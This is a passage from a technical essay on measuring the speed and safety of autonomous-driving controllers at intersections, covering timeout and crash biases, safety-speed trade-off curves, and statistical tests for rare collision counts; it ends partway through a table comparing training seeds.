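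Even the 17.1-second average understates the rule's completion time, because a car that would have waited a minute counts as 20 seconds. A rough model puts the average without a time limit at about 34 seconds. It assumes that the crossing itself takes 6.25 seconds and that a usable gap is equally likely to open at any moment. When the rate of gaps is set so that 39.2% of runs finish in time, the successful runs average 12.55 seconds, as in the study. The model has two adjustable numbers and matches two published ones, so the match doesn't confirm it, but it shows how much the time limit can lower the measured average.

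The correction makes little difference when timeouts are rare. On right turns, where the rule timed out in 0.39% of runs, it raises the rule's average completion time from 6.46 to 6.51 seconds.

*Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, uses a different remedy and counts each failed run as twice the controller's own average successful time. In the Challenge scenario this gives 20.2 seconds for the rule, more than the time limit, and 8.1 for the network. However, this method penalizes faster controllers less for their failures. A crash adds 9 seconds for a controller that crosses in 4.5 seconds on average, while a timeout adds 22 for one that crosses in 11. The measure is also undefined for a controller that never succeeds.

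*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) proposes a single number that combines success and speed for robots that navigate to a point indoors. Such a number is convenient for ranking, but it does not show whether a failed run ended in a crash or a timeout.

### Runs that end in a crash

Including runs that end in a crash can make a controller look faster, because a run that crashes after 3 seconds lowers its average completion time. Lifshits and colleagues note that early collisions artificially reduce the number of steps in their travel-time measure. Their own system had no failures and averaged 7.8 steps, while the two comparison methods failed in about a third of runs and averaged 12.7 and 13.2, so the bias probably understates their system's lead.

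Recording a crashed run at the 20-second time limit removes the reward for crashing early, but it treats a crash as a delay of at most 20 seconds. The invented controller that goes at once succeeds in 70% of runs, taking 4.5 seconds on average, and crashes in the rest. The cautious gap rule succeeds in 88%, taking 11 seconds on average, and times out in the rest. With all failures recorded as 20 seconds, the reckless controller still has the lower average time, 9.2 seconds against 12.1.

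It is better to exclude crashed runs from the average completion time, count timed-out runs at the time limit, and report the collision rate alongside the average. In the Challenge scenario, the network's average is then 8.0 seconds and the rule-based controller's is still 17.1 seconds.

Leaving out crashed runs also biases the average completion time, because a controller tends to crash in difficult traffic, where a careful one would have waited longest. This hardly matters at a collision rate of 0.84%, but it matters a lot in the hidden-car experiment of Isele and colleagues, where the time-to-go network crashed in 29.2% of runs with the shortest obstacles. Its average is 12 seconds without the crashed runs and 26 seconds if each of them counts as the full 60-second limit, so the average is a poor measure of how fast the controller is.

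*Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019) counts timeouts as failures and reports a collision-to-timeout ratio to show whether a controller fails more often by crashing or by waiting. Its new controller had a ratio of 0.45, compared with 0.72 for the older one. The ratio doesn't show how often a controller fails, since 1 collision and 2 timeouts give the same value as 100 and 200. It is also undefined when nothing times out, as with the time-to-go network on right turns. Reporting the collision and timeout rates separately would avoid both problems and take no more space.

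### Near misses, braking and deadlock

A collision rate also doesn't show how close the other runs came to a collision. Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a conflict point and another reaching it, partly measures this. Liu and colleagues measured it in their 273 left turns with Autoware.Universe. It was above 1.5 seconds in more than 90% of the collision-free runs but below 1 second in 18. In 13 of those 18 it was zero, because both cars occupied the conflict point at overlapping times without touching.

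Seven runs ended in a collision, bringing the total that reached a margin of zero to 20. Small differences in position probably decided which of the 20 counted as collisions. The count of 20 is a steadier basis for comparing two controllers than the count of seven.

In all seven crashes, the car braked in time but too gently. It braked from the start of the test, with peak braking of only 3.4 to 3.6 metres per second squared, roughly a third of what tyres can do on a dry road.

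Post-encroachment time measures the gap between cars regardless of which driver created it. Two seconds may separate the cars only because the oncoming driver braked hard. Isele and colleagues therefore recorded how long other cars spent braking, and Bouton and colleagues also recorded how long other cars stood still. Neither measure distinguishes a second of light braking from a second of emergency braking.

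Braking times, like completion times, need care to compare. In the Challenge scenario, other cars braked for 1.65 seconds with the rule and 1.98 with the time-to-go network, and Isele and colleagues called the controllers comparable. But the rule's runs lasted about twice as long. If braking adds up over a run, the network's traffic braked about 2.5 times as much per second, which makes the network look aggressive. It looks considerate when braking is measured per successful crossing, because the rule got far fewer cars across. By that measure, other cars braked for 2.0 seconds with the network and 4.2 with the rule.

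The other cars also brake for each other, so the ego car doesn't cause all of that braking. Running the same traffic without the ego car and subtracting the braking that still occurs would largely show how much the ego car causes.

A deadlock is a standstill that nobody resolves, unlike an ordinary wait for a gap. Sisask and colleagues describe a typical case from CARLA in which the car controlled by their policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was coming the other way. The two cars braked in time, but then neither moved.

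*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* reports both deadlocks and collisions for its unprotected left turn. All five planners share a prediction model and an optimization method but differ in how they use the predictions.

| How the planner predicts other cars | Collisions | Deadlocks | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several futures for each candidate plan, with updated probabilities (new planner) | 0% | 5% | 2.62 m/s |
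| Several futures, ignoring its own plan | 5% | 15% | 2.60 m/s |
| Futures that depend only on its previous plan | 5% | 10% | 2.34 m/s |
| One most likely future for each candidate plan | 10% | 20% | 2.51 m/s |
| Several futures for each candidate plan, with fixed probabilities | 10% | 30% | 2.32 m/s |

Each planner drove only 20 runs, so a single run changes a rate by 5 percentage points and the ranking could easily change. Still, the two planners with the most collisions also had the most deadlocks. Better predictions can reduce both, so a controller that crashes more does not necessarily wait less. Average speed would have shown little of this, because the planner with six times as many deadlocks as the new planner was only 11% slower.

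How often the ego car crosses first is a more direct measure of caution. In an intersection test in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a controller designed to be safe against whatever the other driver does crossed first in 2.6% of runs, while one that probes the other driver's intentions crossed first in 48.5%. Both are model predictive controllers, and an experimenter could choose a rule-based baseline from this family that is almost as timid or as assertive as they like.

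### Sweeping the threshold

A gap rule's threshold sets how cautious the controller is. Each threshold gives one average completion time and one collision rate, so varying the threshold traces a curve. A table that lists a single setting shows one point on that curve.

To illustrate a sweep, suppose the ego car needs 5 clear seconds to cross one lane, where a new car arrives each second with probability 0.2. With a threshold of *k* seconds, it goes as soon as the next *k* seconds are clear. If *k* is less than 5, a car arrives during the remaining seconds with probability 1 − 0.8^(5 − *k*). Suppose also that 1 in 100 drivers who then need to brake fails to.

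| Threshold | Average wait | Collisions per 10,000 runs | Time saved per extra collision, against the next threshold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.8 s | 49 | 12 minutes |
| 3 s | 1.8 s | 36 | 15 minutes |
| 4 s | 3.2 s | 20 | 17 minutes |
| 5 s | 5.3 s | 0 | no extra collisions |
| 6 s | 8.1 s | 0 | – |

The 6-second threshold adds 2.8 seconds to the wait without preventing any collisions. Every setting below 5 seconds shortens the wait but allows more collisions.

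Now suppose a learned policy waits 2.5 seconds on average and collides 15 times in 10,000 runs. Compared with the rule at 5 seconds, it is 2.8 seconds faster and has 15 more collisions, which settles nothing. The sweep allows two fairer comparisons:

- **At an equal collision rate.** If the rule uses the 5-second threshold in a quarter of runs and the 4-second one in the rest, it also has 15 collisions, with an average wait of 3.7 seconds. The learned policy is 1.2 seconds faster.
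- **At an equal time.** If the rule mixes the 3-second and 4-second thresholds to wait 2.5 seconds on average, it has 28 collisions. The learned policy has 13 fewer.

The learned policy does better on both completion time and collisions. If it had collided 30 times, it would have been worse than a rule-based controller with a lower threshold, but a table with only the 5-second setting would still have shown it as 2.8 seconds faster.

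The settings that no other setting beats on both time and collisions form a Pareto frontier. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) defines this as the set of trade-offs where improving one objective necessarily worsens another, and trains truck-driving policies along it for safety, time and energy. Training on a weighted sum of objectives can miss frontier points that lie in a dent in the curve. This doesn't matter for averages over many runs, because choosing at random between the policies on either side of the dent does at least as well.

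### The 2018 network against the rule's whole curve

Isele and colleagues varied the rule's threshold, plotted crossing time against collision rate for the four easier scenarios, and reported that the network outperformed the rule's entire curve in every one. They left Challenge off the plot because of its scale, but reported similar results there. This comparison is much stronger than the one in the main table, which shows the rule only at its zero-collision setting.

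The network's time advantage looks secure. It saved an average of 1.6 to 2.2 seconds per successful run over nearly 10,000 runs. Averaging only successful runs also favours the rule, because its higher thresholds produce more timeouts, so a plot that corrected for this would probably show a larger lead for the network.

The collision side is weaker. In three of the four scenarios, the network's position on that axis rests on a single collision.

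The network has also not been compared with a rule that uses a separate threshold for each lane. Such a rule would have a different trade-off curve, probably a better one on wide roads.

Part of the network's time advantage may come from other drivers making room for it, which the plot doesn't show. Isele and colleagues observed that the network aimed to pass very close behind a car that had just gone by, unlike how they drive themselves. It could also anticipate whether an approaching car had enough time to brake. On right turns, other cars braked for 0.45 seconds with the network and 0.31 seconds with the rule at its safest setting. Lowering the rule's threshold would also make other cars brake more, so the network might still do better, but the study gives no braking figures for the rule's other thresholds.

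Some later comparisons have not gone this far. *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses nearly the same rule, again with a threshold chosen to give zero crashes, and compares its successes and timeouts with those of a learned policy as traffic gets denser.

### Learned policies with a dial

A learned policy has no threshold to adjust, but reward conditioning, the method behind BehaviorBench's cautious and aggressive cars, gives it a similar control. The network takes reward weights as an input, so an engineer can change them without retraining it and plot a trade-off curve for the learned policy too.

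*CoPark* (2026) does this for a policy that parks cars among other moving cars:

| Setting | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 75.3% | 2.0% |
| Default | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Aggressive | 89.1% | 8.7% |

Moving from the safety setting to the default adds about 4.5 successes for each extra collision, but moving from the default to the aggressive setting adds slightly less than one, a trade very few people would accept.

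Researchers studying road driving often train policies with adjustable caution but test them at only one setting. Sisask and colleagues drew the collision penalty at random for every car in training, then set all reward weights to their maximum for the tests. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) fixes its policy to a single "careful-driver" setting. Both choices are reasonable for a car that should drive carefully, but readers cannot tell how much time the caution adds or whether slightly less caution would have been nearly as safe.

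The training records of Sisask and colleagues suggest that the collision weight affects how often cars collide, at least at the low end of its scale from 0 to 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. About 19% of pairs of cars include such a car, so those pairs collided roughly four times as often as the others. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because a collision ended the run only for cars with a weight of at least 0.5, and the others could collide again. The method also has a limit, since raising the weight of the penalty for leaving the road above 0.25 made no further difference.

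Distelzweig and colleagues come closest to measuring a trade-off curve for intersections and other dense traffic. They started with the "normal" driving style of their reward-conditioned policy, changed one weight at a time, and tested each version on their 1,000 interactive scenes with Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) traffic. The last column gives the time needed to travel 100 m at their mean speeds.

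| Setting | At-fault collisions | Mean speed | Time for 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.7% | 8.95 m/s | 11.2 s |
| Collision penalty cut tenfold | 4.9% | 9.16 m/s | 10.9 s |
| No penalty for a short time to collision | 4.8% | 9.69 m/s | 10.3 s |
| No penalty for discomfort | 3.9% | 9.79 m/s | 10.2 s |
| Speed limit cut from 20 to 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 m/s | 14.9 s |

Cutting the collision penalty is a poor way to save time. It saves a quarter of a second per 100 m and causes 12 more collisions in 1,000 scenes, or about 21 seconds saved per added collision. Dropping the comfort penalty saves nearly a second and adds only 2 collisions, a difference that could be chance, but it makes the ride rougher, with 5.1 comfort violations per scene instead of 0.6. Much of the slowness passengers notice may come from the comfort settings, so they are the better place to start for an experimenter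 who wants a faster controller.

With the ego car in IDM traffic, the "cautious" style collided about as rarely as the normal one, despite its lower speed limit and longer distances. The 6-second threshold in the small example likewise increases completion time without measurably improving safety.

### The price of a collision

The time saved per extra collision measures how one controller trades safety for speed against another. On right turns, the time-to-go network saved 1.83 seconds per run compared with the rule and collided in 0.04% of runs, so it saved 1.83/0.0004 = 4,575 seconds, or about 76 minutes, per collision. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only four collisions. The table repeats the calculation for all five scenarios, counting timeouts as 20 seconds and excluding crashed runs, which raises the right-turn figure to 78 minutes.

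| Scenario | Time saved per run | Extra collisions per 10,000 runs | Time saved per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.9 s | 4 | 78 minutes |
| Left | 1.8 s | 1 | 4.9 hours |
| Left2 | 2.3 s | 1 | 6.3 hours |
| Forward | 1.5 s | 1 | 4.3 hours |
| Challenge | 9.1 s | 84 | 18 minutes |

In the Challenge scenario, the time the network saves per collision depends heavily on how completion times are averaged. The saving is 9 minutes using successful runs only, and about 51 minutes using the rough estimate of 34 seconds for the rule without a time limit.

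The training reward also implies a trade-off, in which one collision counts as much as 11/0.05 = 220 seconds of waiting, without discounting. On right turns, the sequential network saved 1.04 seconds per run over the rule and collided in 0.47% of runs, which is 221 seconds saved per collision. It therefore did about as well as the rule by its own reward, although completion times alone would favor the network.

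In the hidden-car experiment, the rule with creeping succeeded in 83% to 88% of runs and took about 29 seconds. If timeouts are counted as 60 seconds, the creep-and-go network saved between 4 and 7.5 minutes per collision. If that experiment used the same reward, the network was doing roughly what its designers had asked for, and more training with that reward might not have made it much safer.

Other studies set similar prices, usually without calling them that:

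- Lifshits and colleagues give +50 for a successful crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for each one-second step. One collision equals 70 seconds.
- *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) argues that a car must avoid collisions at any cost, then sets the penalty at −50.
- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, use a driving score made up of 80% success rate and 20% speed relative to the maximum. For a car that averages 10 m/s over 100 m where the maximum is 20 m/s, one extra failure per 100 runs cancels out a saving of 0.74 seconds per run. One failure therefore equals about 74 seconds.

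One of the driving scores Hu and colleagues report also appears too high. On a route with two sets of traffic lights, they list a standard learned policy with a success rate of 0.79 and a driving score of 0.96. At that success rate, their formula allows a score of at most 0.83 unless the car exceeds the maximum speed. Readers should probably rely on the separate success and collision rates instead.

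Whether a trade-off is defensible depends on what time and collisions are worth outside the simulator. Suppose an hour of a traveller's time is worth $20 and the cheapest collision costs $1,000 in repairs. Avoiding a collision is then worth at least 50 hours of waiting. At the same rate, the 220 seconds in the 2018 reward are worth $1.22, and the 78 minutes saved on right turns are worth $26. The time the network saves on right turns would justify at most about one collision in 96,000 runs, but it collided once in 2,500.

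Drivers waiting behind the ego car also save time, so the comparison should include them. If ten people each saved as much time as the ego car's passenger, the right-turn figure would reach 13 hours, well short of 50. The three scenarios with a single collision would approach or exceed 50 hours, but an injury would cost far more than $1,000. The people who save time are also not always the ones who get hit.

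A fixed penalty per collision ignores severity. Sisask and colleagues make the penalty grow with speed, so that it is three times as large for a collision at 20 m/s as for one at a standstill. This is an improvement, but the increase is probably too small, since the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed.

The collision penalty that trains a policy well is a separate number from the delay that a city or a carmaker should accept to avoid a collision. In the 2018 reward, equating a collision with 50 hours of delay would mean a penalty of about 9,000, while a success earns 1. A policy facing such a penalty can easily learn never to move, and Isele and colleagues describe shaping a reward to reach zero collisions as a known difficulty.

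A different approach is to cap the risk and minimize time under the cap. In constrained reinforcement learning, which Hu and colleagues use, training adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it while the policy exceeds the cap and lowering it otherwise. When they simulated an unprotected left turn in denser traffic, a standard policy collided in 8% of runs, the same policy with a risk cap in 5%, and their own method in 2%. In lighter traffic, the standard policy collided in 1% of runs with or without the cap, and their own method in 2%. All of these rates are too high for a real street. If a policy collided at an acceptable rate, such as once in 100,000 crossings, a test of 10,000 runs would usually show no collisions.

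## What a small number of collisions can show

A policy that averages one collision per 10,000 crossings has a 37% chance of completing a test of 10,000 crossings without a collision. A policy that collides a tenth as often has about a 90% chance. A test with no collisions is therefore consistent with either policy, and standard calculations show that a result of four or seven collisions is also consistent with a wide range of collision rates.

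### From a count to a range of rates

If every run has the same chance *p* of a collision and no run affects another, the number of collisions in *n* runs follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* collisions is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With a true rate of 0.04%, 10,000 runs produce 4 collisions on average. If the whole test were repeated many times, about 80% of the repeats would have between 2 and 6 collisions, about 2% would have none, and about 5% would have eight or more.

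A reader of a results table, by contrast, knows the count but not the true rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, contains every true rate at which the observed count would not be unusually high or low. For 4 collisions in 10,000 runs, the lower end is 0.011%, the rate at which 4 or more collisions would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 0.102%, the rate at which 4 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is more than nine times the lower one. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which means that over repeated experiments, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

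The Wilson interval is easier to calculate by hand and gives similar answers:

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*k*(1 − *k*/*n*) + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For 4 collisions in 10,000 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the collision rate is (5.92 ± 4.36)/10,004, or 0.016% to 0.103%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable for rare events. When there are no collisions, it gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the true collision rate is known to be zero.

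| Collisions | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10,000 | 0% | 0 to 0.037% | 0 to 0.038% |
| 1 of 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.0003% to 0.056% | 0.002% to 0.057% |
| 4 of 10,000 | 0.040% | 0.011% to 0.102% | 0.016% to 0.103% |
| 7 of 40,000 | 0.018% | 0.007% to 0.036% | 0.008% to 0.036% |
| 84 of 10,000 | 0.84% | 0.67% to 1.04% | 0.68% to 1.04% |

The four nonzero counts come from the time-to-go network in the 2018 Honda study. The relative uncertainty in a collision rate depends much more on the number of collisions than on the number of runs. With 84 collisions, the true rate is known to within about a quarter of its value, but with one collision it could be five times higher or thirty times lower than observed.

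When a test produces no collisions, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the true collision rate. If the rate per run is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit is therefore about 0.03%. The table gives 0.037% for the same result because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which changes 3/*n* to 3.7/*n*. To show that a policy collides less than once in 100,000 crossings, researchers would need 300,000 runs without a collision, which is one reason some of them deliberately make the simulated traffic dangerous.

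### Fisher's exact test

On right turns in the 2018 study, the time-to-collision rule had no collisions in 10,000 runs and the time-to-go network had 4. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split this uneven would be if both controllers had the same true collision rate. Each controller drove half of the runs, so under that assumption each of the four collisions was equally likely to come from either one. The chance that all four came from the network is (1/2)^4, or 6.25%, and the chance that all four came from the rule is the same, so the two add up to 12.5%.

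That probability is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.125 means that chance fairly often produces a split like 0 against 4. It does not show that the two controllers are equally safe on right turns.

Across the four easier scenarios, the rule had 0 collisions in 40,000 runs and the network had 7. The same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 0.016, which looks like good evidence that the rule is safer.

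Isele and colleagues tuned the rule-based controller to zero collisions. If the tuning runs were also the test runs, Fisher's test on the collision counts isn't valid evidence, because it assumes that the controller's count could have been something other than zero.

Such tuning can easily produce a zero by chance. Suppose three thresholds have true collision rates of 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.005%. An engineer tries them in that order, with 10,000 new runs each, and stops at the first one without a collision. The chance of a collision-free test is 14% for the lowest threshold, 37% for the next and 61% for the highest. In 78% of such searches, the engineer picks one of the three and reports a collision rate of zero, even though all three cause collisions. Fixing the threshold and then running 40,000 new episodes would avoid this problem and takes little compute in SUMO. If the rule still had no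 collisions against the network's 7, the p-value of 0.016 would stand.

Some differences in the 2018 study are too large for tuning to explain. In the Challenge scenario the network had 84 collisions and the rule had none. Even if the rule avoided four or five collisions by luck, it would still be clearly safer. The two networks can also be compared with each other, because neither was tuned to have zero collisions. On right turns the sequential network had 47 collisions and the time-to-go network had 4. If their true collision rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion tests.

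Two collision rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap by eye, as readers often do, is too strict a test. If one controller had 7 collisions in 40,000 runs and another had 19 in the same number, their exact intervals would be 0.007% to 0.036% and 0.029% to 0.074%. These overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

### How many runs a comparison needs

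Researchers can calculate the number of runs before they start. They choose the two rates they want to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the power, which is the chance that the test finds a significant difference if those are the true rates. For each controller the number of runs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a collision rate of 0.04% from one of 0.02% takes about 118,000 runs per controller (7.85 × 0.0006/0.0002²). The 7.85 is roughly the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power.

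| Rates to tell apart | Runs per controller |
|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | 1,100 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 |
| 0.04% and 0.02% | 118,000 |
| 0.04% and 0.01% | 44,000 |
| 0.04% and 0.03% | 549,000 |

In each of the top three rows, one controller has half the collision rate of the other, and the test needs roughly 70 collisions in total across both controllers. Reaching that number takes more runs when collisions are rarer. With 10,000 runs per controller, a test comparing collision rates of 0.04% and 0.02% would find a significant difference about one time in 20. The 2018 study was large by the standards of the field, but much too small to show that one controller had half the collision rate of another on the easier scenarios.

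Running 118,000 simulations of at most 20 seconds each is practical in a traffic simulator like SUMO, since they add up to less than a month of simulated driving. Most tests that render camera images are too slow for that many, so they tend to have a few hundred runs.

According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), a paper on comparing robot policies, adding runs and testing again after getting a p-value of 0.08 amounts to p-hacking, because the usual tests are valid only for a number of trials fixed in advance. If two controllers are equally safe and a team checks the results five times during the study, stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, the team will report a difference in about 14% of studies instead of 5%.

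The paper proposes a sequential test called STEP, which allows repeated checks and aims to reach a conclusion in as few trials as possible. It works on outcomes that are either success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to other measures, which for an intersection could include completion time. Neither method changes how rarely collisions occur, but both can reduce the number of runs needed when one controller is much worse than the other.

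### Twenty runs, and five

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, published in August 2026, tests five planners on 20 runs each of an unprotected left turn. The new planner had no collisions, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its collision rate extends to 17%, so a planner that crashes in one turn out of six could also have had none. The other planners had one or two collisions each. The largest difference, 0 against 2 collisions in 20 runs, has a p-value of 0.49.

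The deadlock counts differ more, but even the widest gap, 1 run against 6, has a p-value of 0.09.

The study also tested the planners on merging from an on-ramp, where the new planner again had no collisions in 20 runs and the others had 2, 3, 4 and 5. The difference between 0 and 5 is the strongest collision result in the paper, with a p-value of 0.047, but one fewer collision would have raised the p-value to 0.11. The new planner had no more collisions than any other planner in either scenario, so it may well be safer, but the size of its advantage is almost unknown.

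Small studies are at least easy to check, because every percentage must match a whole number of runs. For the third scenario, merging into an adjacent lane, the paper also gives 20 runs but reports merge rates of 37.5%, 56.25%, 62.5% and 75%. A rate of 56.25% is impossible with 20 runs. All four rates fit 16 runs (6, 9, 10 and 12 merges), so four runs per planner are probably missing from that table. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

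Bench2Drive has only five routes for each scenario type. A planner that completes all five has a success rate of 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends down to 48%. If a rival completes three of the five, the p-value for the difference is 0.44. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if one planner completes all five routes and the other completes at most one, or if one completes four and the other completes none.

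### Collisions that come in clusters

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Test scenes often are not independent, which makes the intervals too narrow and the p-values too small.

In *MOVER* (2026), published in November, Li, Jiang and colleagues are unusually open about this. Their method is meant to help a learned planner use parts of the scene that change little, such as a waiting pedestrian, by learning how much weight to give each part. They tested it in open loop on recorded drives, checking for collisions 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead at 5,119 moments, for 15,357 checks in total. They trained four versions, with and without the learned weights, and with and without a pair of extra training penalties for position errors and for getting too close to others.

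| Version | Collisions in 15,357 checks |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, no extra penalties | 31 |
| Equal weights, extra penalties | 29 |
| Learned weights, no extra penalties | 23 |
| Learned weights, extra penalties (full MOVER) | 18 |

The full version had 18 collisions against 29 for its equal-weights counterpart, or 38% fewer, but the p-value is 0.14. For 18 against 31, it is 0.09. Li and colleagues call the differences directional and add that even these p-values are too optimistic, because one moment can count as a collision at more than one of the three horizons and neighbouring moments come from the same drive. Counting only the checks 3 seconds ahead removes the repeated counting and leaves the full version with 14 collisions against 23, with a p-value of about 0.19.

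The abstract of *MOVER* reports a collision rate of 0.12%, against 0.23% for an earlier planner, ResWorld. These rates correspond to 18 and about 35 collisions, and the difference has a p-value of about 0.03. But ResWorld's rate comes from its own paper, and Li and colleagues warn that collision-detection software may differ between papers. The comparisons between their own four versions are fairer but inconclusive.

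Neighbouring moments can be far from independent. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined four learned planners on recorded drives from the same dataset. In 7.4% to 8.1% of the moments, the planned path came within 1 m of another road user. That is several hundred moments per planner, but merging consecutive ones left only 67 to 115 separate episodes. A dangerous situation that lasts three seconds appears in the data as half a dozen collisions, and a test that treats them as separate events overstates the evidence.

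Repeated runs at the same place cause the same problem in closed loop. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that a clustered test is worth is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per place and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs at the same place, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). Xiong and colleagues also had 2,439 closed-loop runs, but from only 14 scenes, or about 174 runs per scene. These runs give about as much information as 133 independent runs if the correlation is 0.1, and 28 if it is 0.5.

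The correlation is usually unknown, so Xiong and colleagues used a bootstrap over scenes, which needs no estimate of it. The procedure for 14 scenes is:

1. Draw 14 scenes at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the runs of each drawn scene together and calculate the difference between the two methods.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. The rest span the 95% interval.

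Xiong and colleagues compared two ways of predicting that a planner's path will lead to a collision, a learned monitor and a hand-written rule that checks for overlapping paths. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a colliding plan than to a safe one. On the closed-loop runs, the learned monitor led by 7.4 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.4. On recorded drives from 150 scenes, it led by 11.7 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 15.1, less than half as wide. The closed-loop result was less precise because its thousands of runs came from only 14 scenes, and the paper rests its comparison mainly on the recorded drives.

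The bootstrap handles rare collisions poorly. If a controller had no collisions, neither does any resample, so the interval is again zero to zero. If all of a controller's collisions happened in one of the 14 scenes, 35% of the resamples leave out that scene and have no collisions. That fairly reflects how much the evidence depends on one scene.

A reader can sometimes spot clustering from a study's design alone. Liu and colleagues recorded seven collisions with Autoware.Universe and ran each test case three times, so the collisions could have come from as few as three cases or as many as seven. In the 2018 study, SUMO drew the traffic at random for each run, so clustering matters less there.

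### The same episodes for both controllers

Dependence between runs sometimes helps. If both controllers drive the same episodes, the difficult ones are difficult for both, and the comparison can focus on the episodes where their results differ, as McNemar's test does.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* compares the learned planner VAD with and without an added hand-written layer on the same 220 Bench2Drive routes. The layer leaves VAD itself unchanged but adjusts its plan, rejects plans predicted to lead to a collision, and brakes when a radar detects something close ahead. VAD succeeded on 46 routes alone and 63 with the layer.

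How strong this evidence is depends on how many routes both versions completed, which the paper does not give. Suppose it was 35:

| | Extra layer succeeds | Extra layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| VAD alone succeeds | 35 | 11 |
| VAD alone fails | 28 | 146 |

The 35 and 146 routes on which the two versions had the same outcome don't show which is better. Of the 39 routes on which they differed, the version with the extra layer did better on 28 and worse on 11. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of doing better on any of those 39 routes, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 11 would happen about 1% of the time.

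The p-value depends heavily on how many routes both systems completed. If the extra layer had completed every route that VAD completed, the split would be 17 to 0 and the p-value about 0.00002. If they had completed no routes in common, the split would be 63 to 46 and the p-value about 0.13. Publishing the four numbers in such a table takes little effort and lets any reader run the test.

The team used the pairing for the driving score, which rose by 13.6 points, with a paired bootstrap interval from 10.1 to 17.2. They give no test for collisions, which fell from 117 to 97. If collisions are treated as independent events, that drop has a p-value of about 0.19. The car with the extra layer also drove farther, so its collisions per kilometre fell proportionally more, from 8.19 to 5.62, and allowing for distance lowers the p-value to about 0.01. But one car can collide several times on one route,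 so neither p-value is reliable. Resampling whole routes would give a reliable test.

A statistically significant drop in collisions can also occur because the car makes less progress. When the team removed the part of the extra layer that rewards forward progress, collisions on the first 36 routes fell from 10 to 2 (p ≈ 0.04), but completed routes fell from 22 to 15. The team notes that a stalled car may never reach the place where the conflict happens.

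Pairing helps less in simulators where other cars react than it does on recorded traffic. Two controllers that start with the same random seed meet the same traffic only until one of them does something different. The other cars then respond to that difference, and the two episodes diverge. Pairing usually still helps because the planned arrivals match.

### One network or the whole method

Ten thousand runs of one trained network give much less information about the training method than about that network, because the same method produces a different network with a different training seed (the random starting point of a training run).

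If a method produces networks with a true collision rate of 0.01% half the time and 0.07% the other half, its average rate is 0.04%, but testing a single network will give an estimate of about 1 or about 7 collisions per 10,000 runs. More runs of that network make the estimate of its own rate more precise, but not the estimate of the method's average. Isele and colleagues report one collision rate per network and scenario, without the variation between training seeds, so their 4 collisions on right turns could reflect an unusually good or bad training run as well as luck in the test.

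In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained every method with 20 seeds on eight simulated robot tasks with safety limits, none of them driving on roads. They then calculated how the confidence interval for the final score narrows as seeds are added. The interval extended about 90% of the average score to each side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. After that it narrowed slowly, and on the hardest tasks it still extended about 30% to each side with 20 seeds, because some training runs failed outright.

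Three seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two of the eight tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results, but many driving papers use one or three.

The closed-loop results of *MOVER* show how much three seeds can establish. Li and colleagues trained the full and equal-weights versions three times each and drove every network through the 220 Bench2Drive routes.

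| Training seed | MOVER, driving score | Equal weights, driving score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.61 | 96.25 | +0.36 |
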